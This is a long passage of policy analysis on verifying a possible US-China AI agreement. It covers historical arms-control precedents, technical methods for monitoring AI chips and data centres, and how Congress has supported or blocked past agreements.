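A chip rental that depends on what inspectors count can begin only once the inspectors have access. The rival first opens its sites, and the United States transfers nothing valuable until it is satisfied that the monitoring works. American governments have often required verification in this way before sharing nuclear technology.

The rule appeals to sceptics because it does not require them to trust anyone. If the checks fail, the country loses some time but no technology. The rule also answers a common objection to slowing AI down. When asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, quotes the remark as a sign of how contested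 one-sided restraint is.

However, the rule leaves open who decides whether the checks are good enough, and why a rival should open its sites before receiving anything. The United States faced both problems within a year of bombing Hiroshima.

### The exchange ban and the Baruch Plan

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, wrote the rule into law. It banned exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive use were in place. Fear of spies had made the bill stricter. That February, Canadian police had detained members of a Soviet spy ring, and a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, soon confessed to passing atomic secrets to Moscow.

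The Act did not define "effective," and Congress never passed the resolution. The ban hurt Britain most. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and British leaders had secret wartime promises of further cooperation that most of Congress had never seen. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949, with help from spies, whom a ban on official exchanges could not stop. In 1954 Congress gave up waiting for worldwide safeguards and allowed civilian nuclear cooperation under agreements with individual countries.

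The financier Bernard Baruch had presented the American plan for those worldwide safeguards to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onward. It would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The plan would take effect in stages, with other countries accepting a survey of their uranium and opening their territory to inspectors early on. The United States would release its knowledge gradually, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

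Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and only then work out the controls. Moscow objected that under Baruch's stages it would reveal its uranium deposits and much of its industry while the United States kept the only bombs. If Washington then decided that the controls were inadequate, the process could stop with the Soviet Union already exposed. Americans could reply that Gromyko wanted them to disarm in exchange for a promise. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

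Stalin was building his own bomb and might have refused any plan, but Gromyko had identified the weakness in checking first. The rule protects the country that is ahead by shifting the early risk to the one that is behind. China would face a similar choice over AI. Opening its data centres would show American officials how well their export controls were working and where Chinese computing power was most vulnerable, before China had received anything.

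### Reactors for China

The closest precedent with China is an agreement on civilian nuclear power that took more than twelve years to come into use. Officials initialled it during President Ronald Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984, but the administration held it back because of reports that China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme, and the two governments didn't sign it until 23 July 1985.

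The 1985 US-China nuclear cooperation agreement was meant to let American companies sell reactors to China. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China had no duty to accept international inspection. The agreement described bilateral safeguards as unnecessary and called only for "mutually acceptable arrangements" to exchange information and visit sites. Senator John Glenn and other critics thought this far too vague.

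Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but forbade any exports under it until the president certified three things. The first was that the arrangements for information and visits could ensure that China used American supplies only for peaceful purposes. The second was that China had provided more information about its policy on the spread of nuclear weapons and was not breaking the relevant American law. The third was that the United States remained free to refuse if China asked to reprocess fuel. The administration also had to send Congress a report and then wait 30 days while Congress was in session.

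Reagan and George H. W. Bush never made the certifications. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added another condition, that China give clear assurances that it was not helping any other country acquire nuclear explosives. In 1996 the American press reported that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a part used in machines that enrich uranium. That May, China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. In 1997 it issued new export controls and told Washington that it would not start any new nuclear projects with Iran. President Bill Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and exports became possible in March.

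Supporters of strict conditions can claim some credit for these changes. Access to American reactors was one of the few things China wanted that Congress controlled, and Chinese export practice in 1998 was much better than in 1985. But China had other reasons to change, including the threat of sanctions over Pakistan, and the magnets were shipped while the conditions were in force. American companies also lost sales during the delay, when China bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia.

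A reactor design is still worth buying after twelve years, but most AI methods on offer would lose their value before a certification process even a tenth that long was finished.

The certifications also covered only peaceful use, so they did not protect against theft. Westinghouse agreed in 2007 to build four reactors in China and to transfer a large amount of technology. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking Westinghouse and other companies. The prosecutors accused one officer of stealing designs for the reactors' pipes in 2010, while Westinghouse was building the plants.

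### The cyber pledge of 2015

Those charges were part of the pressure behind Xi and Obama's promise in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The pledge came with ministerial talks and a hotline but no means of inspection, and it is hard to see how inspection could have worked, since neither government would let the other examine its hackers' computers. The pledge also covered only theft intended to help companies compete and left both governments free to spy for national security, so an investigator who traced a break-in to a Chinese ministry would still have had to prove why the ministry wanted the files.

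Private security companies supplied most of the public evidence. CrowdStrike reported within a month that hackers it linked to China had targeted seven American technology and drug companies, the first on the day after the announcement. In June 2016 FireEye described a steep fall in Chinese break-ins. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American exposure of the hackers had contributed. Detected break-ins could also have fallen because the hackers became more careful.

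This uncertainty hurt the pledge's defenders in good years as well as bad ones. In 2016, when the figures looked encouraging, the administration could not show that the agreement was the reason. When American officials accused China of violations in 2018, China denied it, and the two countries had no agreed procedure for deciding who was right. The November understanding on human involvement in military decisions has the same weakness, because an outsider can't see whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a command post.

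### When rivals can check each other

Rival countries seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though both would save money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, American Political Science Review, 2020) attributes this to a conflict between transparency and security. A country must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if both countries can safely allow enough openness to expose cheating, and often at least one of them can't.

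The evidence comes from the Cold War, the great powers between the world wars, and Iraq after 1991. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but kept obstructing UN inspectors, which convinced many governments that it was hiding more. Iraq also had reason to be secretive because the inspectors worked close to the units that protected Saddam Hussein, and American planners drew on what inspections had revealed to choose bombing targets in December 1998.

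Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technologies with civilian uses in *Dual Use Deception* (International Organization, 2023). They ask how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and any access reveals more about the inspected state if the technology is deeply embedded.

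| | Technology stands apart | Technology is deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Light checks suffice and expose little | Light checks suffice, but visits need tight limits |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Intrusive checks are needed and tolerable | Intrusive checks are needed and expose too much |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" for cooperation. Biology is a good example because a vaccine plant and a germ-weapons plant can use the same equipment, and drug companies guard their processes closely. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

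AI looks even worse on both counts. The same chips, and often the same model, can serve a bank, a hospital and an air force, sometimes from the same building. A rule that allowed civilian AI but banned military AI would fall in the dead zone.

Negotiators can instead choose limits that are easier to verify. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a model's user is a soldier but could still count chips, or tell whether a site is training a new model or only running an existing one. Moving chips into separate buildings designed for inspection would reduce what each visit exposes. Most AI verification proposals use one or both of these approaches. Training can still be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, however, because some modern training has a model produce huge numbers of practice answers, which from the outside resembles serving customers.

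### What inspectors could check in 2026

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory these processors need. They think inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

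Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Intelligence agencies could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Epoch had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

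A government can check where a chip is by sending someone to look, a well-established but intrusive method. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes a newer method that needs no visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The paper suggests using export controls as a trial run, since the United States has its own reasons to track the chips it sells and could learn which methods work before any agreement depends on them.

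Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that official timelines and company publications did not match what the images showed at sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs a conspicuous amount of cooling equipment for its small footprint. One program for recognising data centres from above found every site in its sample larger than that and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

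Inside a known data centre, inspectors would want to learn what the chips are doing without seeing the owner's secrets. In the paper that quotes Vance, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose tapping all the wires that carry information in and out. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the inspecting country receives only the fingerprints. Later, that country picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to feed the original data into a sealed facility that checks whether it complies with the rules. The owner can't substitute innocent data because the fingerprint would not match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a similar design in which the facility would repeat a sample of the work and report only an answer agreed in advance. This design is meant to add less than 10 percent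 to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Another approach is to measure the electricity that processors draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the supply to a graphics processor and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use. A program trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recorded stretches of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it in five ways. When forbidden training alternated with permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds. Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising what kind it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's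 capacity, though further checks cut the amount that could be hidden to about 6 percent.

Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. This rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and engineers could wait for several warnings in a row before acting. But two hostile governments would still need a way to tell a fault from an attempt to cheat, which *A system overview* calls the attribution problem. The monitor would deter nobody if a cheating government could blame every alarm on a malfunction. But treating every malfunction as cheating would soon end the agreement. The two sides would have to agree in advance on steps for investigating an alarm, each revealing a little more than the last.

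Nobody has yet shown that all these parts work together at full scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware engineering firm's pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial on two servers with 16 chips in total, in which a government-funded institute will try to defeat the monitoring and publish the results even if it succeeds. Lucid warns that the result will be "not a treaty-grade verification stack," and that nobody has solved how to extend it to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress report that rates physical security and the safe installation of taps as "not on track." Both companies sell or hope to sell this technology, so their caution is more credible than their optimism. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies said in a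 statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Fortune, 2026).

Monitoring chips also does not control ideas, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review the methods and data used in monitored training runs, but acknowledges that this could not stop a country from developing new methods in a secret data centre and using them there. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A considered this gap fatal. Another answered that most such discoveries depend on large experiments, so limits on chips would slow them too.

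### 98.5 percent or sixteen chips

Proposals for a binding agreement differ widely in how much hidden computing they would tolerate. Under Plan A, the United States and China would trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, and move them to sites that both countries could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would capture 98.5 percent of them, using monitoring technology that is one or two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten. The plan assumes that China hides 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them for the most dangerous project it can manage. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

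In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that is far stricter. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two servers, so Lucid's whole trial would fit under the limit. The treaty would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

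Plan A's 98.5 percent is an estimate of the share of chips auditors would find. The treaty draft's 16 is a legal limit on what anyone may keep in one place, and inspectors might not find every violation. The practical difference is still large. Epoch attributed about 1.12 million of the chips it counted to China, and auditors who missed 1.5 percent of those would miss about 17,000 chips.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the size of the training run that the agreement bans. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half its theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic, a secret site would need the following times to break each limit.

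| Hidden H100s | Could outsiders find the site? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Almost certainly not by looking | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | Much harder | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless someone hides it deliberately | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, but concealment is possible | 3 hours | 4 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷, present methods would probably find most sites large enough to matter before they finished training. With a limit of 10²⁴, a site too small to recognise from above could break the rule in under two weeks, so enforcement would depend heavily on informers, sales records and spies. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and because better training methods will make runs of a given size more powerful over time. Any fixed limit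 will therefore become less safe as those methods improve.

Opponents could attack either proposal. An administration that adopted Plan A would have to tell Congress that China might be hiding about 17,000 chips and that this was acceptable. One that adopted the treaty draft would be promising a level of control that outside observers could not confirm. The draft does have an advantage in a dispute, because inspectors who found 100 undeclared chips in a container would not have to prove what the chips had been doing. Having them there would already be a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information, which are the two things American opponents most want to avoid.

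### How much proof is enough

Opponents can use demands for verification to prevent any agreement. No inspector can prove that a country has no secret data centre, so an opponent can always ask for one more check. The 1946 Act left Congress free to decide what "effective" meant, and Congress never declared the condition met. The reactor agreement gained a new condition after Tiananmen, before the old ones had been met.

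American demands for inspections have sometimes backfired. In 1987, during talks on a treaty to eliminate medium-range missiles, the Reagan administration proposed inspections of almost any suspicious site at short notice. When the Soviet Union showed that it would accept, American intelligence agencies and arms companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and the administration narrowed its proposal. An American demand to inspect Chinese AI sites would similarly invite a Chinese demand to inspect those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

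Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, gave the Senate a workable standard in the hearings on that missile treaty. He argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Under this test, a few hidden missiles did not matter if they could not change the military balance. To apply this test to AI, officials would have to state before negotiations how much hidden computing power would be dangerous and how long the country would need to react.

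*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate that time. In its model, two countries pause AI development but keep adding chips, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can catch up with the frozen frontier. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years. As this warning time shrinks, more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the value of cooperation to the two countries.

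In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months, when the time to respond has fallen to just under seven months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, still short of the five-year pause in Plan A, and doubling it would make an agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the values of the benefits and costs and took many of the other inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the exact dates mean little. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the loss of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Including that loss would presumably shorten the agreement.

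Gan's result complicates the complaint about shifting standards. If chips keep accumulating, monitoring that was good enough in the first year may be inadequate in the third, and a senator who then asks for more could be right. A written standard would help distinguish that senator from one who will never be satisfied. It could specify the response time the country needs and let technical staff recalculate each year how much monitoring that requires. Opponents could still dispute the numbers, but they would have to say which one was wrong.

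### The Joint Verification Experiment

One argument of this kind ended with a shared experiment. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that Moscow had probably exceeded the limit, based on the strength of the shock waves recorded by distant instruments. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves unusually well, which made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

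The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. The two governments agreed to try both methods on each other's tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules for checking the treaty, which included both methods and visits to the test sites. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to none.

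The experiment was only partly responsible for this. Relations had also improved enormously under Mikhail Gorbachev, and private American scientists had already set up instruments near the Soviet test site in 1986. But because of the experiment, senators could ask people who had used the method at the Soviet test site whether it worked, instead of accepting an official's assurance that it should.

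Advocates of AI verification want to repeat this experiment. Amodo names it as an inspiration, and Bucknall and colleagues, who rate verification among the less risky subjects for joint research, cite it as a project that helped advance arms control. An AI version could be quite small. One country could run a secret mixture of permitted and forbidden work on a few hundred older chips while the other's engineers tried to identify the forbidden work. The two would then swap roles and publish how much each had caught. Neither would need to bring a frontier model or the newest hardware.

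Chinese engineers would learn something from a trial about how to fool American monitors, but *A system overview* points out that a determined cheat could build a copy of the equipment and practise in secret anyway. American engineers would also be looking for weaknesses, and it is better to find them in a trial than after an agreement depends on the equipment.

The nuclear experiment had advantages that a similar AI experiment would lack. A treaty had already set the limit at 150 kilotons, so the scientists only had to find out whether they could measure it. No government has agreed on a limit for AI, so engineers have to guess what they should be able to detect. Both governments also owned their test sites and could order the staff to admit foreigners. An American president would have to persuade a company to let Chinese engineers near its machines, or buy a small cluster for the purpose,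 which would cost about $3 million per 100 H100s at 2025 prices.

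## Support in Congress and from both parties

A successful trial can show senators that monitoring works, but it gives them no reason to help a president they oppose or deal with a rival they distrust. Presidents have used several methods to win over such senators, and have also tried to bypass them by choosing a form of agreement that needs no vote.

### Four legal forms

An AI agreement with China could take four forms. The forms that need more votes are harder to obtain, but they protect the agreement from the next president less than one might expect.

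| Form | Who has to approve it | How a later president can leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Give the notice the treaty requires, in practice without asking Congress | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
| Law-backed agreement | A majority in both houses, usually with 60 senators willing to end debate | Give notice, though related laws stay until Congress repeals them | First US-Soviet limit on missile launchers, 1972 |
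| Executive agreement | The president | Give notice | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
| Informal understanding | The president or a senior official | Stop complying | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, by 88 votes to 2. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later without a vote. Senators had little recourse, because in 1979 the Supreme Court had dismissed a suit against President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority. Congress has since tried to restrain presidents by law. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty. The first Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that notice and argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A stronger law from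 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress, but nobody has tested it.

Treaties have still tended to last longer than informal deals. The missile defence treaty lasted almost thirty years and the Iran deal little more than two. Part of the difference is a selection effect, though, since a president can get the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs only for something that is already popular.

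A president may not be entirely free to choose the form of an agreement. A 1961 law allows the United States to accept a militarily significant limit on its armed forces or armaments only through a treaty or an act of Congress. An incident channel sets no such limit, so it requires neither. But if a president agreed to cap training runs and the cap covered models built for the Pentagon, opponents could reasonably argue that the law applied.

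Informal understandings are also less private than they used to be. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of any non-binding arrangement that could significantly affect foreign policy. It must also send any other non-binding arrangement that the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The rules have exceptions for military and intelligence arrangements.

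### Senators at the talks

When arms talks with the Soviet Union resumed in Geneva in 1985, the Senate had not approved three arms treaties that presidents had signed with Moscow in the 1970s. That January the Republican leader, Robert Dole, and the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, set up the Senate Arms Control Observer Group, with about a dozen members from both parties. The senators travelled to Geneva, where they questioned the American delegation and talked informally with the Soviet one, but did not negotiate. Their visits let negotiators hear their objections while there was still time to change the text.

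The Senate approved the treaty on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and START by 93 to 6 in 1992. It is hard to say how much the group contributed. The first treaty reassured conservatives because it was Ronald Reagan's, and it required Moscow to destroy far more warheads than Washington had to. Even so, Malcolm Wallop, one of the group's original Republican members, was among the five senators who voted against it.

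In return, the administration gave up some control, because it had to share confidential positions with senators from the other party, including Al Gore, who ran for president in 1988. Well-informed senators were also more demanding critics. In May 1988, Senate leaders delayed debate on the missile treaty until the two governments resolved a disagreement about inspections. The delay probably helped the treaty, since the same argument would otherwise have come after it took effect.

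The group had been largely inactive for years when the Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999.

Senate leaders could create a similar group for the AI dialogue with a short resolution, which Trump could not veto. The practical obstacle is that the AI dialogue has so far consisted of occasional meetings without a published text, whereas the Geneva talks went on for months at a time and produced drafts that a senator could read. Observers would have to settle for briefings before and after each round.

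### The failed first attempt at Nunn-Lugar

In the autumn of 1991 the Democratic chairmen of the two armed services committees, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, proposed letting the president move $1 billion from the defence budget to help the collapsing Soviet Union. They put the money into the final version of the annual defence bill, although neither house had voted on the proposal. On 5 November Harris Wofford won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania after campaigning on domestic problems, and members of both parties became afraid of anything that looked like foreign aid. President George H. W. Bush did not back the plan, and its sponsors withdrew it on 13 November.

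Twelve days later the Senate approved half that amount by 86 votes to 8. Nunn now had a Republican partner, Richard Lugar of Indiana, and the two had invited colleagues to hear Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, explain what could happen to thousands of Soviet warheads if the country fell apart. They had also changed the purpose of the money, with $400 million of the $500 million for securing and destroying weapons and the rest for transporting emergency aid. The money still came from the Pentagon, and the law favoured American contractors. A senator could accurately describe the programme as defence spending.

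Support from both parties made the Nunn-Lugar programme unusually durable. It survived the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994 and three changes of president, and helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Its work in Russia shrank sharply in 2013 because Moscow would not renew the underlying agreement.

The sponsors accepted conditions in return for this support. Each year the president had to certify that the recipients were committed to, among other things, keeping their arms control promises. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration could not certify this for Russia because of concerns about its chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver. Lugar later lost a 2012 Republican primary to a challenger who attacked his readiness to work with Democrats, although his age and long absence from Indiana also hurt him.

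AI cooperation lacks two advantages that Nunn and Lugar had. Their programme took weapons away from the rival, so no one could seriously say that it strengthened Moscow in the way that joint AI research might strengthen Beijing. It also produced evidence that a visiting senator could photograph, such as a missile cut into pieces, whereas an incident channel works by preventing misunderstandings, which leaves no such visible evidence.

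### What New START cost

President Obama signed New START with Russia in April 2010. Senate approval required 67 votes, so he needed Republican support. Many Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona for guidance, and he thought the government was neglecting its nuclear laboratories and factories. That November, the administration raised its planned ten-year spending on them from $80 billion to about $85 billion. It also assured senators that the treaty would not stop American missile defences.

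Kyl voted no, but the Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. The money had made it easier for those Republicans to say that they were not weakening the country. A new Senate with more Republicans was about to take office, so the treaty might have failed if the negotiation had taken longer.

The bargain also caused disputes later. After Congress and the White House agreed on spending limits in 2011, the weapons budget fell short of the plan, and Republicans accused Obama of breaking his word. Some supporters of arms control thought he had accepted a new generation of nuclear weapons in exchange for a modest reduction. New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia had suspended its part in the treaty, but the American nuclear modernisation programme that helped to pass it continues.

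A concession of this kind for an AI agreement is easy to imagine, because sceptics have already said what they want. On 20 November 2026, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, the Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar asked the administration to give American developers of downloadable models access to federal computing power. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, includes their warning that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. An administration could offer the computing power in exchange for their agreement not to oppose the dialogue. Much as Obama did, it would win tolerance for a safety agreement by speeding up the development that worries the agreement's supporters.

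### A review vote without an endorsement

Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty, because he could not have got 67 votes for it. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen."

Congress wanted a say in any deal, so in May it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. The vote was 98 to 1 in the Senate, with only Cotton opposed, and 400 to 25 in the House. The act gave Congress time to review a deal, which turned out to be 60 days, and the president could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed until that time was up. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and opponents would need two thirds of both houses to override him. He therefore needed only 34 senators to keep the deal, whereas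 a treaty would have needed 67.

Opponents never got a resolution of disapproval through Congress, so the president did not have to veto one. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 required. The House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 to 162. The deal went ahead even though a majority of each house was on record against it.

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Obama a legal way to get the Iran nuclear deal through a hostile Congress. It also removed the complaint that he was hiding the deal from Congress. But no Republican in either house had voted for the deal, so none had a reason to defend it later. The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continuing to suspend sanctions served American interests. Trump did so twice, refused in October 2017 and left the deal on 8 May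 2018.

The review act required a president who disliked the Iran nuclear deal to say something in its favour four times a year, but it did not cause the US withdrawal. When Trump refused to certify the deal, Congress gained a fast procedure for restoring the sanctions, and the Republican Congress did not use it. Trump could have left the deal with or without certifying it.

### How one sentence closed a field

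Cooperation in space shows how little effort opponents need to restrict it. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added the spending clause that still restricts the agency's work with China. The clause forbade both NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to "coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China. Congress later added an exception for certified work, but NASA has to consult the FBI and notify Congress before using it.

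The White House tested the clause almost at once, in May 2011, when its science office spent about $3,500 on meetings and a dinner with Chinese officials. Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not stop the president from conducting diplomacy through the officials of his choice, and the two opinions still conflict.

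NASA was more cautious than the law required. In 2013 it turned Chinese astronomers away from a California conference on planets outside the solar system, and some American scientists announced a boycott. Wolf told NASA that it had misread his clause, which covered only bilateral work, and the agency reversed its decision.

Wolf left Congress in January 2015, but his clause has stayed in the annual spending bills. Keeping it takes no effort, while a member who wants to remove it has to work on something that helps China. The clause's exception does work, but slowly. China brought rock back from the Moon in December 2020, NASA certified three years later that American researchers could apply for samples, and two American universities were among the recipients China announced in 2025.

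Supporters say that the ban protects American technology, and opponents point out that China has since built its own space station. Neither point settles whether the ban has worked, since no one knows what China would have learned from NASA or built without it. The ban could also affect the AI dialogue, because recent versions of the clause still name the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios runs, as well as NASA. If he took a leading part, an opponent of the dialogue could demand to see the certificate. The clause does not name the Treasury, where Bessent works, but Congress could add it with a few words.

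### Bills on AI research and AI agreements

The broadest attempt to do the same for AI came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would forbid imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also ban American investment in Chinese AI, and research that Americans conduct in China or with Chinese organisations. Some violations could carry up to twenty years in prison. Read literally, the research ban would cover joint work on safety as well as on weapons. The bill attracted little support and stalled in committee.

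A narrower proposal, the SAFE Research Act, came closer to becoming law. In 2025 the House added it to its version of the defence bill. It would have denied federal science grants to researchers who had recently worked with Chinese institutions that the government considers a security risk. Universities objected, and negotiators left it out of the final law. In one respect it would have hurt safety research more than Hawley's bill, because it applied to past collaborations and many American AI safety researchers have Chinese co-authors.

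Most of the 2026 bills restrict goods rather than contacts. Cotton's bill would require makers of advanced chips to build in location tracking, and exporters to report any chips that go astray. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), a House committee approved a similar version in March by 42 votes to none, and the Senate's Republican leaders on defence agreed to put Cotton's into the annual defence bill. Nvidia, OpenAI and Google belong to a trade group that wants it left out. A second Senate bill, from the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chuck Schumer among others, would press allied countries to stop selling China chipmaking machines. Another bipartisan package, which IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reported in August, would tighten export controls, protect American technology from espionage and have the government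 track what Chinese AI can do.

A 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new Department of AI has written safety rules, and have that department work with the State Department towards international bans. The bill has almost no chance of becoming law under Trump. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, declined to endorse it and asked for "a more measured approach," as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

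### Two letters from Democrats

Members of Congress who want an agreement with China put their names to two letters before the September summit. All of them were Democrats.

On 18 September, 29 House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked for shared standards and red lines, a standing channel for emergencies, measures to keep advanced capabilities from third parties, and meetings between American and Chinese researchers. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) excerpts the letter's call for a dialogue that is "focused and practical" and deals with dangers neither country can manage alone. One of the 29, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents the District of Columbia and cannot vote on bills.

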